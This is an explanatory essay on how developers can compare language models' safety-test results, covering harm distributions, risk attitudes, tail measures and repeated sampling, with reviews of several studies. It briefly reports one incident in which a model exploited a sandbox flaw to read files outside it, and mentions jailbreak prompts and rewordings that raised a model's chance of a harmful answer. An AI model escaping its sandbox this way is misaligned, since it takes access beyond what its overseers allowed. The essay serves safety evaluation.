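# What risk attitude developers should adopt when comparing models whose harms are spread unevenly across prompts

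## Harm scores, harm distributions and attitudes to risk

Developers test large language models for safety by sending them a set of prompts and grading the responses. They can use the grades to choose which of several candidates to release, such as versions of one model with different safety training. They often reduce each model's grades to one figure, such as the average severity of the responses or the share graded as harmful. But two models can have the same average even if one does a little harm on every prompt and the other answers nearly every prompt safely but does severe harm on the rest. The choice between them depends on how much worse a severe harm is than a slight one, and perhaps also on whether unevenness is bad in itself. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, treats these as questions about attitudes to risk.

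Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse harmful requests outright, and the other to give as much help as the safety policy allows. On malicious requests for help with illicit activity, the second model failed slightly more often, though the extra failures were probably less severe. A developer who only counts failures on those prompts would choose the model trained to refuse, but one who also considers severity might choose the other.

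### From single responses to a distribution

Prompt-level harm is the severity score that a grader assigns to a model's response to one prompt, with higher scores for worse responses. A model's harm distribution is the share of prompts that receive each score.

Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, give a real example. Human annotators graded 1,250 responses from two OpenAI models on a scale from 0 (safe) to 3 (high). They found 1,109 responses safe, 95 low, 39 medium and 7 high. A yes-or-no measure turns this into a harmful-response rate of 11.3%, and the rate would be just the same if all 141 harmful responses had been high. The average severity does better, since it would rise from about 0.16 to 0.34 in that case. Yet the average loses information too. The 1,250 responses add up to 194 points of severity, and 194 low responses would give that total, but so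 would 64 high responses and a single medium one. (The annotators wrote the prompts to cover every level of severity, so none of these shares is an estimate of how often harm occurs in ordinary use.)

The scores that evaluators give prompts do not always measure severity. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a query as the probability that the model's response is harmful, where a judge marks each response as harmful or not. The four-level scale of Yuan and colleagues combines severity and probability, so a response can rate "High" because the worst harm it could lead to is severe, or because a moderate harm is very likely to follow. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scores each response from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical failings and unreliability. It combines the four scores by subtracting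 each from 1, multiplying the results and subtracting the product from 1, so four scores of 0.2 combine to about 0.59. In reliability engineering, this formula gives the chance that at least one of four independent parts fails, but Abhishek and colleagues warn against reading their result as a chance of harm. They compare models by the mean of the combined score, its volatility and its average over the worst 5% of prompts, which is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

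The choice between models depends a good deal on whether the scores measure the severity of harm or the chance of it. Suppose the scores are chances, and all harmful responses are equally bad. One model has a 2% chance of responding harmfully to each prompt, while another is certain to respond harmfully to 2% of prompts and never does so on the rest. Someone who sends either model one prompt, drawn at random from the test set, faces the same 2% chance of the same harm. An extra penalty for the uneven model would then need a justification other than the severity of its failures. If the scores are severities, the two prospects differ, because the even model is certain to cause a slight harm and the uneven one has a small chance of causing a grave harm.

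### Three models

The rest of the analysis uses one invented example. A developer tests three models on 1,000 equally weighted prompts and scores each response for severity from 0 (no harm) to 100.

- Model A does harm 2 on every prompt.
- Model B does no harm on 980 prompts and harm 100 on the other 20.
- Model C does no harm on 985 prompts and harm 100 on the other 15.

These scores measure the severity of harm, not its probability, so Model A's response to every prompt is slightly harmful. The mean, which is the total harm divided by the number of prompts, is 2 for A, 2 for B and 1.5 for C. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. Model B has 980 prompts at a distance of 2 and 20 at a distance of 98, so its variance is 196. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is 0 for A, 14 for B and about 12.2 for C.

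The example assumes that the scale has meaningful units, so that a step from 0 to 2 is the same amount of harm as a step from 98 to 100. Many scales lack this property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the case of Mohs' scale of mineral hardness, which is ordinal. Topaz, at 8, scratches talc, at 1, but it would be a mistake to call it eight times as hard. An average on an ordinal scale is hard to interpret, because changing the labels can change the average even when the levels stay in the same order. If the four levels used by Hu and colleagues were labelled 0, 1, 10 and 100 instead of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the 194 low responses would still average about 0.16, while the 64 high responses and one medium would average 5.1. The two averages, which were equal under the original labels, would differ by a factor of more than thirty. How a developer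 could establish that a scale has meaningful units is a problem of measurement, which the example sets aside.

### Averse, neutral, seeking

Expected utility theory supplies the usual way to turn a distribution into a ranking. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and disutility, its negative, a number for how bad. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products; the best option is the one with the highest total. For a harm distribution the shares of prompts take the place of the probabilities, and the lowest total of disutility wins:

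expected disutility = sum over all levels of harm *h* of (share of prompts at *h*) × *d*(*h*)

Here *d*(*h*) is the disutility of harm *h*, and the total is the expected disutility of the response to one randomly drawn prompt. Treating a share of prompts as a probability is a modelling choice, and it is contestable when the model answers millions of people rather than one.

*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) illustrates risk aversion with money. Someone who takes £100 for certain over a 50% chance of £300 gives up £50 of expected money to avoid the possibility of getting nothing. Similarly, a risk-averse developer prefers the less spread-out of two harm distributions with the same mean, so prefers A to B. A risk-neutral developer cares only about expected harm, so is indifferent between A and B and ranks C above both. A risk-seeking developer prefers the more spread-out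 distribution, so prefers B to A.

"Less spread-out" needs its own definition. Economists generally cite *Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970), which compared four. One distribution might count as riskier than another because it equals the other plus random noise that averages zero, because everyone with a concave utility function (one whose curve bends downwards) likes it less, because it has more weight in the tails, or because it has a larger variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the first three definitions are equivalent, and that variance differs from them, when "more weight in the tails" covers any series of mean-preserving spreads, which are shifts of probability from the centre outwards that leave the mean unchanged.

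Model B is a mean-preserving spread of Model A. B's harm scores equal A's score of 2 plus noise that averages zero, lowering the score by 2 on 98% of prompts and raising it by 98 on the remaining 2%. No distribution with a mean of 2 on this scale is more spread out than B's, because all of B's scores are either 0 or 100, the two ends of the scale.

Adding a penalty for the standard deviation to the mean harm is simple, but it can rank models badly. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, a review of how people and governments treat rare disasters, note that a mean-preserving spread always has the larger variance but that a larger variance need not come from a mean-preserving spread. Variance therefore ranks some pairs of distributions on which risk-averse people could reasonably disagree. The penalty can also make a less harmful model score worse. Suppose one model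 does harm 5 on every prompt, and another does harm 5 on half of the prompts and none on the rest. With a penalty of twice the standard deviation, the first scores 5 and the second scores 2.5 plus 5, or 7.5, even though the second never does more harm than the first.

### Which way the curve bends

Most textbook treatments of risk concern money, of which more is better, and people often confuse the signs when applying them to harm. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* states the standard theorem for money, that a concave utility function goes with risk aversion, a straight line with risk neutrality and a convex function (one whose curve bends upwards) with risk seeking. The same holds for harm as long as the curve shows utility. Rothschild and Stiglitz did not require utility to rise with the quantity in question, so their result covers a utility that falls as harm grows. If the curve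 shows disutility instead, risk aversion goes with a convex curve, because disutility is utility turned upside down. "Concave utility over harms" and "convex disutility of harm" therefore describe the same attitude, on which each further unit of harm counts for more than the one before.

Squaring is the simplest example. If *d*(*h*) is *h*², a harm of 2 has disutility 4 and a harm of 100 has disutility 10,000, so the severe harm counts 2,500 times as much as the slight one rather than 50 times. Expected disutility is 4 for Model A, 200 for Model B and 150 for Model C. A developer who squares harms therefore chooses A, even though C has the lowest average harm.

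Taking the square root of each harm gives the opposite curve, and the severe harm then counts only about seven times as much as the slight one. Each further unit of harm adds less than the one before, which psychologists call diminishing sensitivity.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm (risk-neutral) | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | C |
| Mean of squared harm (risk-averse) | 4 | 200 | 150 | A |
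| Mean of square root of harm (risk-seeking) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.15 | C |

With square roots, both uneven models beat A, even though B has the same mean as A. People often respond to losses in this way. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, describe a value function that is commonly convex for losses, meaning that sensitivity diminishes as losses grow. In their later and best-known experiment, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leads to 400 deaths for certain, while the other offers a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the programmes were described in terms of deaths, 78% of subjects took the gamble. When they were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred the certain result. Rheinberger and Treich, who report these figures, found that most of the surveys they reviewed pointed to a preference for the more spread-out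 losses. This evidence concerns hypothetical choices and does not settle how a developer ought to choose. It is still a reason for developers to write down the disutility function, since someone who judges the scores by eye may apply a curve that nobody would defend.

A developer who squares harm scores needs to know only the mean and variance of the distribution, because the mean of the squares always equals the square of the mean plus the variance (for B, 4 plus 196). Other curves require more information about the distribution. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), which also treats a model's scores on a test set as a random variable, makes the related point that ranking by mean and standard deviation presupposes either a quadratic utility or normally distributed scores. Harm scores with many zeros and a few large values are far from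 normally distributed.

The scale used to score harm can also build in an attitude to risk. Abhishek and colleagues convert their combined score into a logarithmic one before averaging, because the original scores cluster just below 1 and the logarithm spreads out the worst cases. A score of 0.5 becomes about 0.7 and a score of 0.99 becomes about 4.6, so a harm that was about twice as large is now more than six times as large. Averaging the new scores is therefore already risk-averse relative to the original ones, and a developer who squared them first would add more risk aversion.

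A developer may prefer A to B for either of two reasons, and the arithmetic is the same for both. The developer may think that a harm of 100 is more than fifty times as bad as a harm of 2, in which case the curve represents a judgement about how bad the harms are. Or the developer may think it exactly fifty times as bad and still dislike the spread. Thoma calls this second attitude "pure" risk aversion, and gives the example of a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Every life counts equally and the gamble saves more people on average, but many people would still choose the certain rescue. If utility measures how good an outcome is, that choice is inconsistent with expected utility theory. The two reasons need different support, because facts about what severe harms do to people are relevant to the first but hardly to the second.

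This section is about the developer's attitude to risk when choosing between models, which is separate from the risk attitude a model shows in its own decisions. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) covers the latter and proposes training AI systems to prefer, say, a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

### The order of the task

A developer comparing models like A, B and C must first measure harm on enough prompts to show the spread. A test of 50 prompts, drawn at random from the 1,000, would miss all of Model B's severe failures more than a third of the time. The developer should then test for dominance, which means checking whether one model is at least as good as another for everyone who prefers less harm. This removes B, because C has fewer severe failures and is otherwise the same. A preference for less harm isn't enough to rank the remaining two models, A and C. The developer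 must then decide what the spread across prompts represents once the model is in use, since a severe failure that one user meets by chance and a fault that thousands meet on the same day may call for different treatment. It makes sense to choose an attitude to risk only after that. Finally, the developer should check how much the answer depends on that attitude. Squaring the harms puts A ahead of C, but a much gentler curve would leave C ahead.

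## Whether average scores have misled in tested models

Most published safety results are rates, such as the share of responses that break a policy or the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A rate is an average that ignores severity. A few studies give enough detail to check whether averages have led anyone to rank real models wrongly.

### How developers report harm

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to defamation. A group of specialised language models labels each response as violating or nonviolating, and the tested model's score is the percentage of its responses labelled violating.

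The score is then converted into one of five grades. A model is graded "Excellent" if no more than 0.1% of its responses are violating. The other grades depend on how its rate of violating responses compares with a reference rate from the best small open-weight models. For example, a rate between half and one and a half times the reference is "Good", and a rate at least three times the reference is "Poor".

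Model A's grade under this scheme would depend on whether the graders count a harm of 2 as a violation. If they do, all of A's responses are violations and it is "Poor"; otherwise, it has no violations and is "Excellent". Models B and C have violation rates of 2% and 1.5% either way, and if C were the reference, both would be "Good". Ghosh and colleagues list a graded severity scale among possible improvements. They also think that mistakes by the grading models are the largest source of error in the scores. They designed the graders to miss as few violations as possible, so the graders wrongly flag many safe responses.

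AI companies also use rates in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, and in the accompanying announcements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity tests using jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests and Sol 41%. Severity is unlikely to change this ranking, since Astra's failures would have to be nearly five times as severe as Sol's on average for the total harm to be equal. If the failure rates had been 8.5% and 10%, a modest difference in severity could have changed the ranking.

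Anthropic reports that some kinds of misbehaviour by its model Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It also describes one incident, which it rates as low in severity, in which the model exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's results on harmful requests and related topics as comparable overall to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Companies do sometimes look at severe cases separately, as when OpenAI states that Astra's improvement over Sol extends to high-severity scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. But none of these figures shows how severity is distributed, so they cannot settle whether the rates rank the models correctly.

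### Eleven models on 901 prompts

Abhishek and colleagues collected full distributions and argue that averages mislead. Their main claim is that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, the worst ends of their distributions.

The researchers gave 11 models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects, drawn from their own earlier test suite and from BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotypes. Three AI judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated each response for the four types of harm, from bias to unreliability, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers combined the ratings into one logarithmic score per response. The table gives each model's mean score and its mean over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the prompts 10,000 times. The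 last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of a model's total score that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

| Model | Mean score | Mean of worst 5% | Share from worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13–0.19) | 1.69 (1.31–2.00) | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 (0.39–0.52) | 3.78 (3.30–4.25) | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 (0.40–0.52) | 3.50 (3.15–3.83) | 38% |
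| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 (0.49–0.63) | 3.87 (3.48–4.27) | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | 3.90 (3.34–4.67) | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 (0.67–0.83) | 4.52 (4.07–4.94) | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 (1.11–1.31) | 5.29 (4.95–5.61) | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 (1.19–1.41) | 5.73 (5.11–6.49) | 22% |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 (1.20–1.45) | 5.99 (5.28–6.88) | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 (1.82–2.12) | 7.93 (6.65–9.33) | 20% |
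| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00–2.31) | 8.40 (6.89–10.17) | 19% |

The mean and the tail score rank the models almost identically. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change position, swapping second and third place, so the rank correlation is about 0.99 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The claim of a twofold difference doesn't fit the table either. Wherever one model's tail score is at least twice another's, its mean is at least 2.8 times as large, so their averages aren't similar. Among the six pairs of models with means within 10% of each other, tail scores differ by at most 13%.

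Abhishek and colleagues highlight two pairs of models. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have almost the same mean, but their tail scores differ by 8%. The confidence intervals for those tail scores overlap over much of their range, though this does not prove that the two models are equally bad, because both answered the same prompts and a paired comparison is more precise. The researchers present the second pair, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, as a "decision flip", where the tail score would change a developer's choice. But gpt-oss-120b ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth on both measures. The 95% interval for the difference between their tail scores runs from −0.23 to 1.25, so the data do not establish which has the worse tail.

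Tail scores are generally harder to estimate than means because they depend on few prompts. For Llama 3.1 405B, the interval extends about 7% either side of the mean and about 20% either side of the tail score. Paired comparisons of tail scores separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models, while a paired test that used all the prompts separated 48.

The researchers also write that the models are much further apart in the tail than on average. This is true of the absolute differences, since the tail scores span 6.7 points and the means only 2. The ratios go the other way. Llama 3.1 405B has about 14 times the mean of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only about 5 times its tail score. Someone who saw only the means would therefore overestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage on the worst prompts. Its failures are rarer, and they make up more of its total. On the other 95% of prompts it averages about 0.08, against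 about 1.8 for Llama 3.1 405B. (All of these ratios are rough guides, because the researchers treat their scores as reliable only for putting responses in order.)

Averages also didn't show which type of harm contributed most to the models' worst failures. Over all prompts, unreliability had the highest average of the four types of harm for every model. On the worst 5% of prompts, bias contributed most for eight of the 11 models, and unreliability for the other three. A developer who used the averages to decide what to fix would start with unreliability, even for those eight models. Part of this difference may come from the logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to whichever type of harm has the highest peaks.

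### A mean that already penalises severe scores

The mean in the table and the tail score may agree partly because the method gives extra weight to high values at several points before it averages over prompts.

Each judge rates several aspects of a response, and the researchers combine many of these ratings by root mean square, which means they square the ratings, average the squares and take the square root. Unreliability, for example, has two ratings. Two ratings of 0.5 give a score of 0.5, but ratings of 1 and 0 give 0.71. The researchers then combine the three judges' scores into a number between the average score and the highest. If two judges give a response 0 and the third gives it 0.9, the result is 0.68 rather than the average of 0.3.

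These two steps raise the score of a response that is bad in one respect or that alarms one judge. The logarithm then makes the average across prompts risk-averse too.

Abhishek and colleagues also report each model's average combined score before the logarithm, which shows how much that step matters. These averages run from 0.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 405B. They put Mistral Large ahead of DeepSeek Chat, so this ranking differs from the tail ranking by two swaps of adjacent models instead of one, but the rank correlation is still 0.98. The logarithm therefore explains little of the agreement between the average and tail rankings, although the root mean square and the judges' formula still affect these averages.

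The choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between mean and tail scores. When the researchers left out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge, three of the 55 pairs of models changed order on the tail score, whereas switching from the mean to the tail score changed the order of one pair. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and the researchers did not check the judges against human ratings.

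A model can score low by refusing to answer or changing the subject, so a low score does not always mean that it handled the question well. The researchers did not measure how helpful the responses were. They also collected only one response per prompt, so some of the worst scores may come from an unlucky response to a prompt that the model usually handles safely. A developer could check for this by sampling each prompt repeatedly.

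### Counting wins instead of averaging

An older result seems to be a clearer case of a misleading average. Nitsure and colleagues compared how well 12 models followed 5,000 instructions. They gave each response a single quality score, which combined eight automatic metrics comparing it with the expected response. Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a measure that leaderboards commonly used at the time. It ranked 11th by first-order dominance, which compares models at every level of quality, and last by second-order dominance, which also allows for risk aversion.

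But a mean win rate is the average share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, and unlike a mean score, it ignores the margin. In the example with three models, C does less harm than A on 985 of the 1,000 prompts, so it wins 98.5% of the comparisons between them. It would win just as many if its 15 failures had a harm of 3 instead of 100, even though its mean harm would fall from 1.5 to 0.045. Flan-T5's sixth place is therefore evidence against counting wins, but it doesn't show how a plain average would have ranked the model. The test also measured the quality of ordinary answers, where a bad score means an unhelpful response rather than a harmful one.

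The same researchers did measure one kind of harm, toxicity. They gave five models about 20,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, and scored the completions with an automatic classifier. Over the whole set, first-order and second-order dominance produced the same ranking, so allowing for risk aversion made no difference. The ranking depended much more on which text the classifier scored. On the toxic openings, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth of five when the classifier scored only its completions, and first when it scored each opening and completion together.

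### Changing the type of mean

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much a ranking depends on the type of average. Its benchmark measures how well 26 models work with very long texts, so higher scores are better. The researchers combine each model's three category scores with a harmonic mean, which is three divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. This penalises uneven models. For example, scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an ordinary mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 54.

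The penalty hardly changed the rankings. The harmonic and ordinary means had a rank correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved more than three places. Huang and colleagues also ranked each model by its worst category alone, the most cautious rule possible. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), this ranking had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the harmonic-mean ranking, and the largest move was seven places. When they included texts of up to a million tokens, the correlation was 0.988 and the largest move was two places.

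These results count against any general claim that ordinary means produce bad rankings. They are weaker evidence about rare harms, because each category score is an average over many tasks. A model that failed completely on 2% of the tasks in a category would lose only about two points out of 100 in that category, and another model could lose the same amount by doing slightly worse on every task. No way of combining the three category scores could distinguish the two. To test whether averaging over prompts hides severe failures, the researchers would have had to vary the type of mean used to combine individual task scores.

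As in the toxicity test, the choice of what to measure changed the ranking more than a mild penalty for unevenness did. When Huang and colleagues extended the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to a million, 20 of the 26 models changed position. Seven moved by at least two places, including GPT-5.2, which fell from fourth to eighth.

### Harm that depends on the user

A grader who sees only a prompt and a response has to imagine who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters for advice on health and personal finance. They used Reddit posts to write questions that any user might ask, then put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such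 as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

An AI judge then rated the safety of each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once with one. Without a profile, the responses averaged about 5, or "safe". When the profile described a highly vulnerable user, the same responses averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, ratings of health advice fell by about a point, and ratings of financial advice hardly changed. For users of low vulnerability, the ratings stayed about the same or rose slightly.

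Users could avoid some of this harm by describing their circumstances. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts from a profile to each prompt. The rating of the advice to highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, but ratings made with and without the full profile still differed by about one point. Results were similar whether the added facts were those that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to mention, because the two lists were nearly the same.

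An average can hide this kind of harm even if the judge knows each user's circumstances. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and gets advice rated 3, while everyone else gets advice rated 5, the average is 4.8, which is close to 5. If the judge never sees the users' profiles, the low ratings are not in the data, so no measure of the tail could reveal them. A developer who wants to know how badly a model can fail therefore has to vary the users as well as the prompts.

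The drop for highly vulnerable users appeared in all three models, so it is better evidence of the size of the harm than of which model is safest. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers did not check the AI judge against human experts. They are more confident of its direction, which was the same for both subjects and every model.

### When the ranking changes

A model's average harm over its worst 5% of prompts equals its mean harm over all prompts, multiplied by the share of its total harm that falls on those worst prompts, divided by 0.05. Ranking two models by this tail average can therefore reverse their ranking by the mean only if the model with the lower mean has a larger share of its harm in its worst 5% of prompts, by enough to outweigh its lower mean.

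Models A and C meet this condition easily. A's mean is 1.33 times C's, but C's harm is 20 times as concentrated, because the worst 5% of prompts account for all of C's harm and only 5% of A's. Those prompts average 30 for C and 2 for A. Among the 11 models that Abhishek and colleagues tested, the largest ratio between two models' concentrations is about 2.8, so two models whose means differ by a larger factor could not have switched order when ranked by their worst 5% of prompts. Models with lower means generally had more concentrated harm, but in all pairs except one, the means differed by a larger factor than the concentrations did.

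Those 11 models came from seven companies and varied greatly in overall safety, which makes different measures more likely to agree. Developers often face closer choices, for example between versions of one model that differ only in their safety training. The means may differ by only a few per cent, and a change in training can make failures rarer but more severe, as may have happened in the comparison by Yuan and colleagues. An average can then favour a model that a risk-averse developer would reject, so the developer needs to see the whole distribution.

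When one model's mean is several times another's, the average is much more likely to rank them correctly, but it may still be a poor guide to whether the better model is safe enough to release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on every measure Abhishek and colleagues reported, with an average combined score of 0.10 out of 1 before the logarithm. On its worst 5% of prompts, that score averaged 0.77.

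## Measuring harm so that its spread can be seen

A developer can compare the spread of harm in two models only if the test recorded it. Many tests don't, because they collect one response per prompt and score it as harmful or harmless.

### One response per prompt, scored 0 or 1

Suppose a grader scores each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The mean score is then the share of responses that are harmful. Two models with the same mean must have the same distribution of scores, so a risk-averse developer has no difference in spread to consider.

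A risk-averse developer can't disagree with the ranking by averages either. Take one model that fails on a share *p* of prompts and another that fails on a larger share *q*. The second distribution is the same as the first, except that a share *q* − *p* of the prompts has moved from 0 to 1. Anyone who prefers less harm must therefore rank the first model at least as high. Expected disutility gives the same answer:

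expected disutility = *d*(0) + *p* × [*d*(1) − *d*(0)]

This rises in a straight line with *p*, and it makes no difference how the disutility curve bends between 0 and 1.

Some rules give the same score to models with different failure rates. The average over the worst 5% of prompts is *p*/0.05 when *p* is below 5% and 1 above that, so a model that fails on 6% of prompts and one that fails on 60% both score 1. Only a rule that sometimes gives a better score for more harm can reverse the ranking. One example is the mean plus the earlier penalty of twice the standard deviation. The variance of 0-or-1 scores is *p*(1 − *p*), so a model that fails on 80% of prompts has a standard deviation of 0.4 and scores 0.8 + 2(0.4) = 1.6, while a model that always fails scores only 1.

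With such data, the choice of cut-off replaces the choice of risk attitude, as with Model A's grade on the AILUMINATE benchmark. To see the spread, a developer has to grade severity on a finer scale or collect several responses to each prompt, and these two methods reveal different things.

### Severity and the chance of harm

Graded severity shows how bad the responses are, while repeated sampling shows how often a given prompt leads to a harmful one. The difference is clearest in the two models described earlier whose harmful responses are all equally bad. The even model has a 2% chance of harm on every prompt, while the uneven model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest. Both pose the same risk to a user who sends one random prompt. A user who sends 50 prompts, each drawn at random, also faces the same risk with either model, about a 64% chance of at least one harmful response.

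The models differ when a user sends the same prompt repeatedly. If the user picks one prompt at random and sends it 50 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is still 64% with the even model (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), but only 2% with the uneven one. Users receive one harmful response each on average with either model, but with the uneven model one user in 50 receives 50 and the others receive none.

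The even and uneven models also differ in who is hurt. If the uneven model's bad prompts all concern one illness, people with that illness bear all the harm. Its failures are also correlated, because everyone who sends a bad prompt gets a harmful response. Someone who wants a harmful response can therefore get one every time once they find a bad prompt. With the even model, they can use any prompt but need 50 attempts on average.

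A developer could therefore prefer one of these models for reasons unrelated to severity, such as fairness between users or concern about many failures at once.

### Variation between prompts, responses and training runs

The law of total variance divides the variation in a model's scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between the prompts' average scores + average variance between responses to the same prompt

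Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies this law to tests of language models. For the two models above, it gives the following:

| | Between prompts | Between responses to the same prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| Uneven model | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0196 |

A test with one response per prompt measures only total harm, which is the same for both models. Two responses per prompt are enough to tell them apart. On 1,000 prompts, the uneven model would give two harmful responses to about 20 prompts, while the even model would average fewer than one such prompt.

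Wang measured both parts for many pairs of models, mostly on coding and mathematics questions. Variation between responses was usually larger than variation between questions, but the balance depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between responses was the larger part at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller at 0.2, while the total hardly changed. All these tests scored correctness, so the balance may be different for harm scores. Wang treats both parts as noise that makes an average less certain, but for a developer who cares about uneven harm, the variation between prompts is part of what the test should measure.

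The division also depends on what counts as one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates variation between test items from variation between wordings of the prompt. The wordings must keep the task, content and answer format the same, or they measure different things. A test that uses only one wording per request can't separate the two kinds of variation.

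"Variance" sometimes refers to differences between training runs. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) use it mainly in this sense in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, which is about how a benchmark should weight its questions, given that AI companies will train their models to score well on it. In their theory, a company is risk-averse about whether its training effort will succeed, so questions with less predictable results should get less weight. With a single question, the best weight is the question's value to society multiplied by *x*/(*x* + *rs*), where *x* is how easily training improves the score, *r* is the company's risk aversion and *s* is the variance. To estimate the variance for each question, they compared eight training runs of a small model that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine things like the order of the training data.

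Variance between training runs is unrelated to the spread of harm across prompts. If a developer retrained Model B several times and it always had the same 20 severe failures, the variance between runs would be zero, but the harm would be just as uneven. Conversely, if one run produced a model that does harm 1 on every prompt and the next produced a model that does harm 3 on every prompt, the runs would differ, but neither model would have any spread. Variance between runs matters when a developer is choosing a training method, but a developer comparing finished models needs the spread within each model.

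### What repeated sampling has found

Angell and colleagues tested how much harm can be missed by checking only one response per query. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful queries from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. For each query, they collected one "greedy" response, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token, and 10,000 random responses at a temperature of 1. An AI judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

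| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy response | Queries with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when each model gave fewer than about 1,000 responses per query, but to more queries when each gave more than that.

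These figures show that many apparently safe responses come from models with a small chance of responding harmfully to the same query. Some of the increase may come from switching from greedy to random responses rather than from drawing more samples. The last column also counts a query with one harmful response in 10,000 the same as a query with 9,000. After 10,000 samples per query, a model with a 0.1% chance of harm on every query would have failed on nearly all of them. A model that always responds harmfully to 1% of queries would have failed on only that 1%, even though its average rate of harm is ten times as high. The last column is therefore a good guide to what a persistent attacker could obtain, but not to average harm.

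Collecting 10,000 responses to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered each model to make harmful responses more common, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each response by how much more or less probable it was in the original model. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

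The researchers then had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make the queries more effective. Rewording often changed the chance of harm by several orders of magnitude. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of harm was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A test with one wording per request can therefore miss a severe failure that users would find by accident.

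Estimates from a random 30% of the rewordings predicted the highest chances of harm among the other 70% fairly well. But a random split puts rewordings of the same query in both groups, so this is weaker evidence that the method can predict failures on new subjects.

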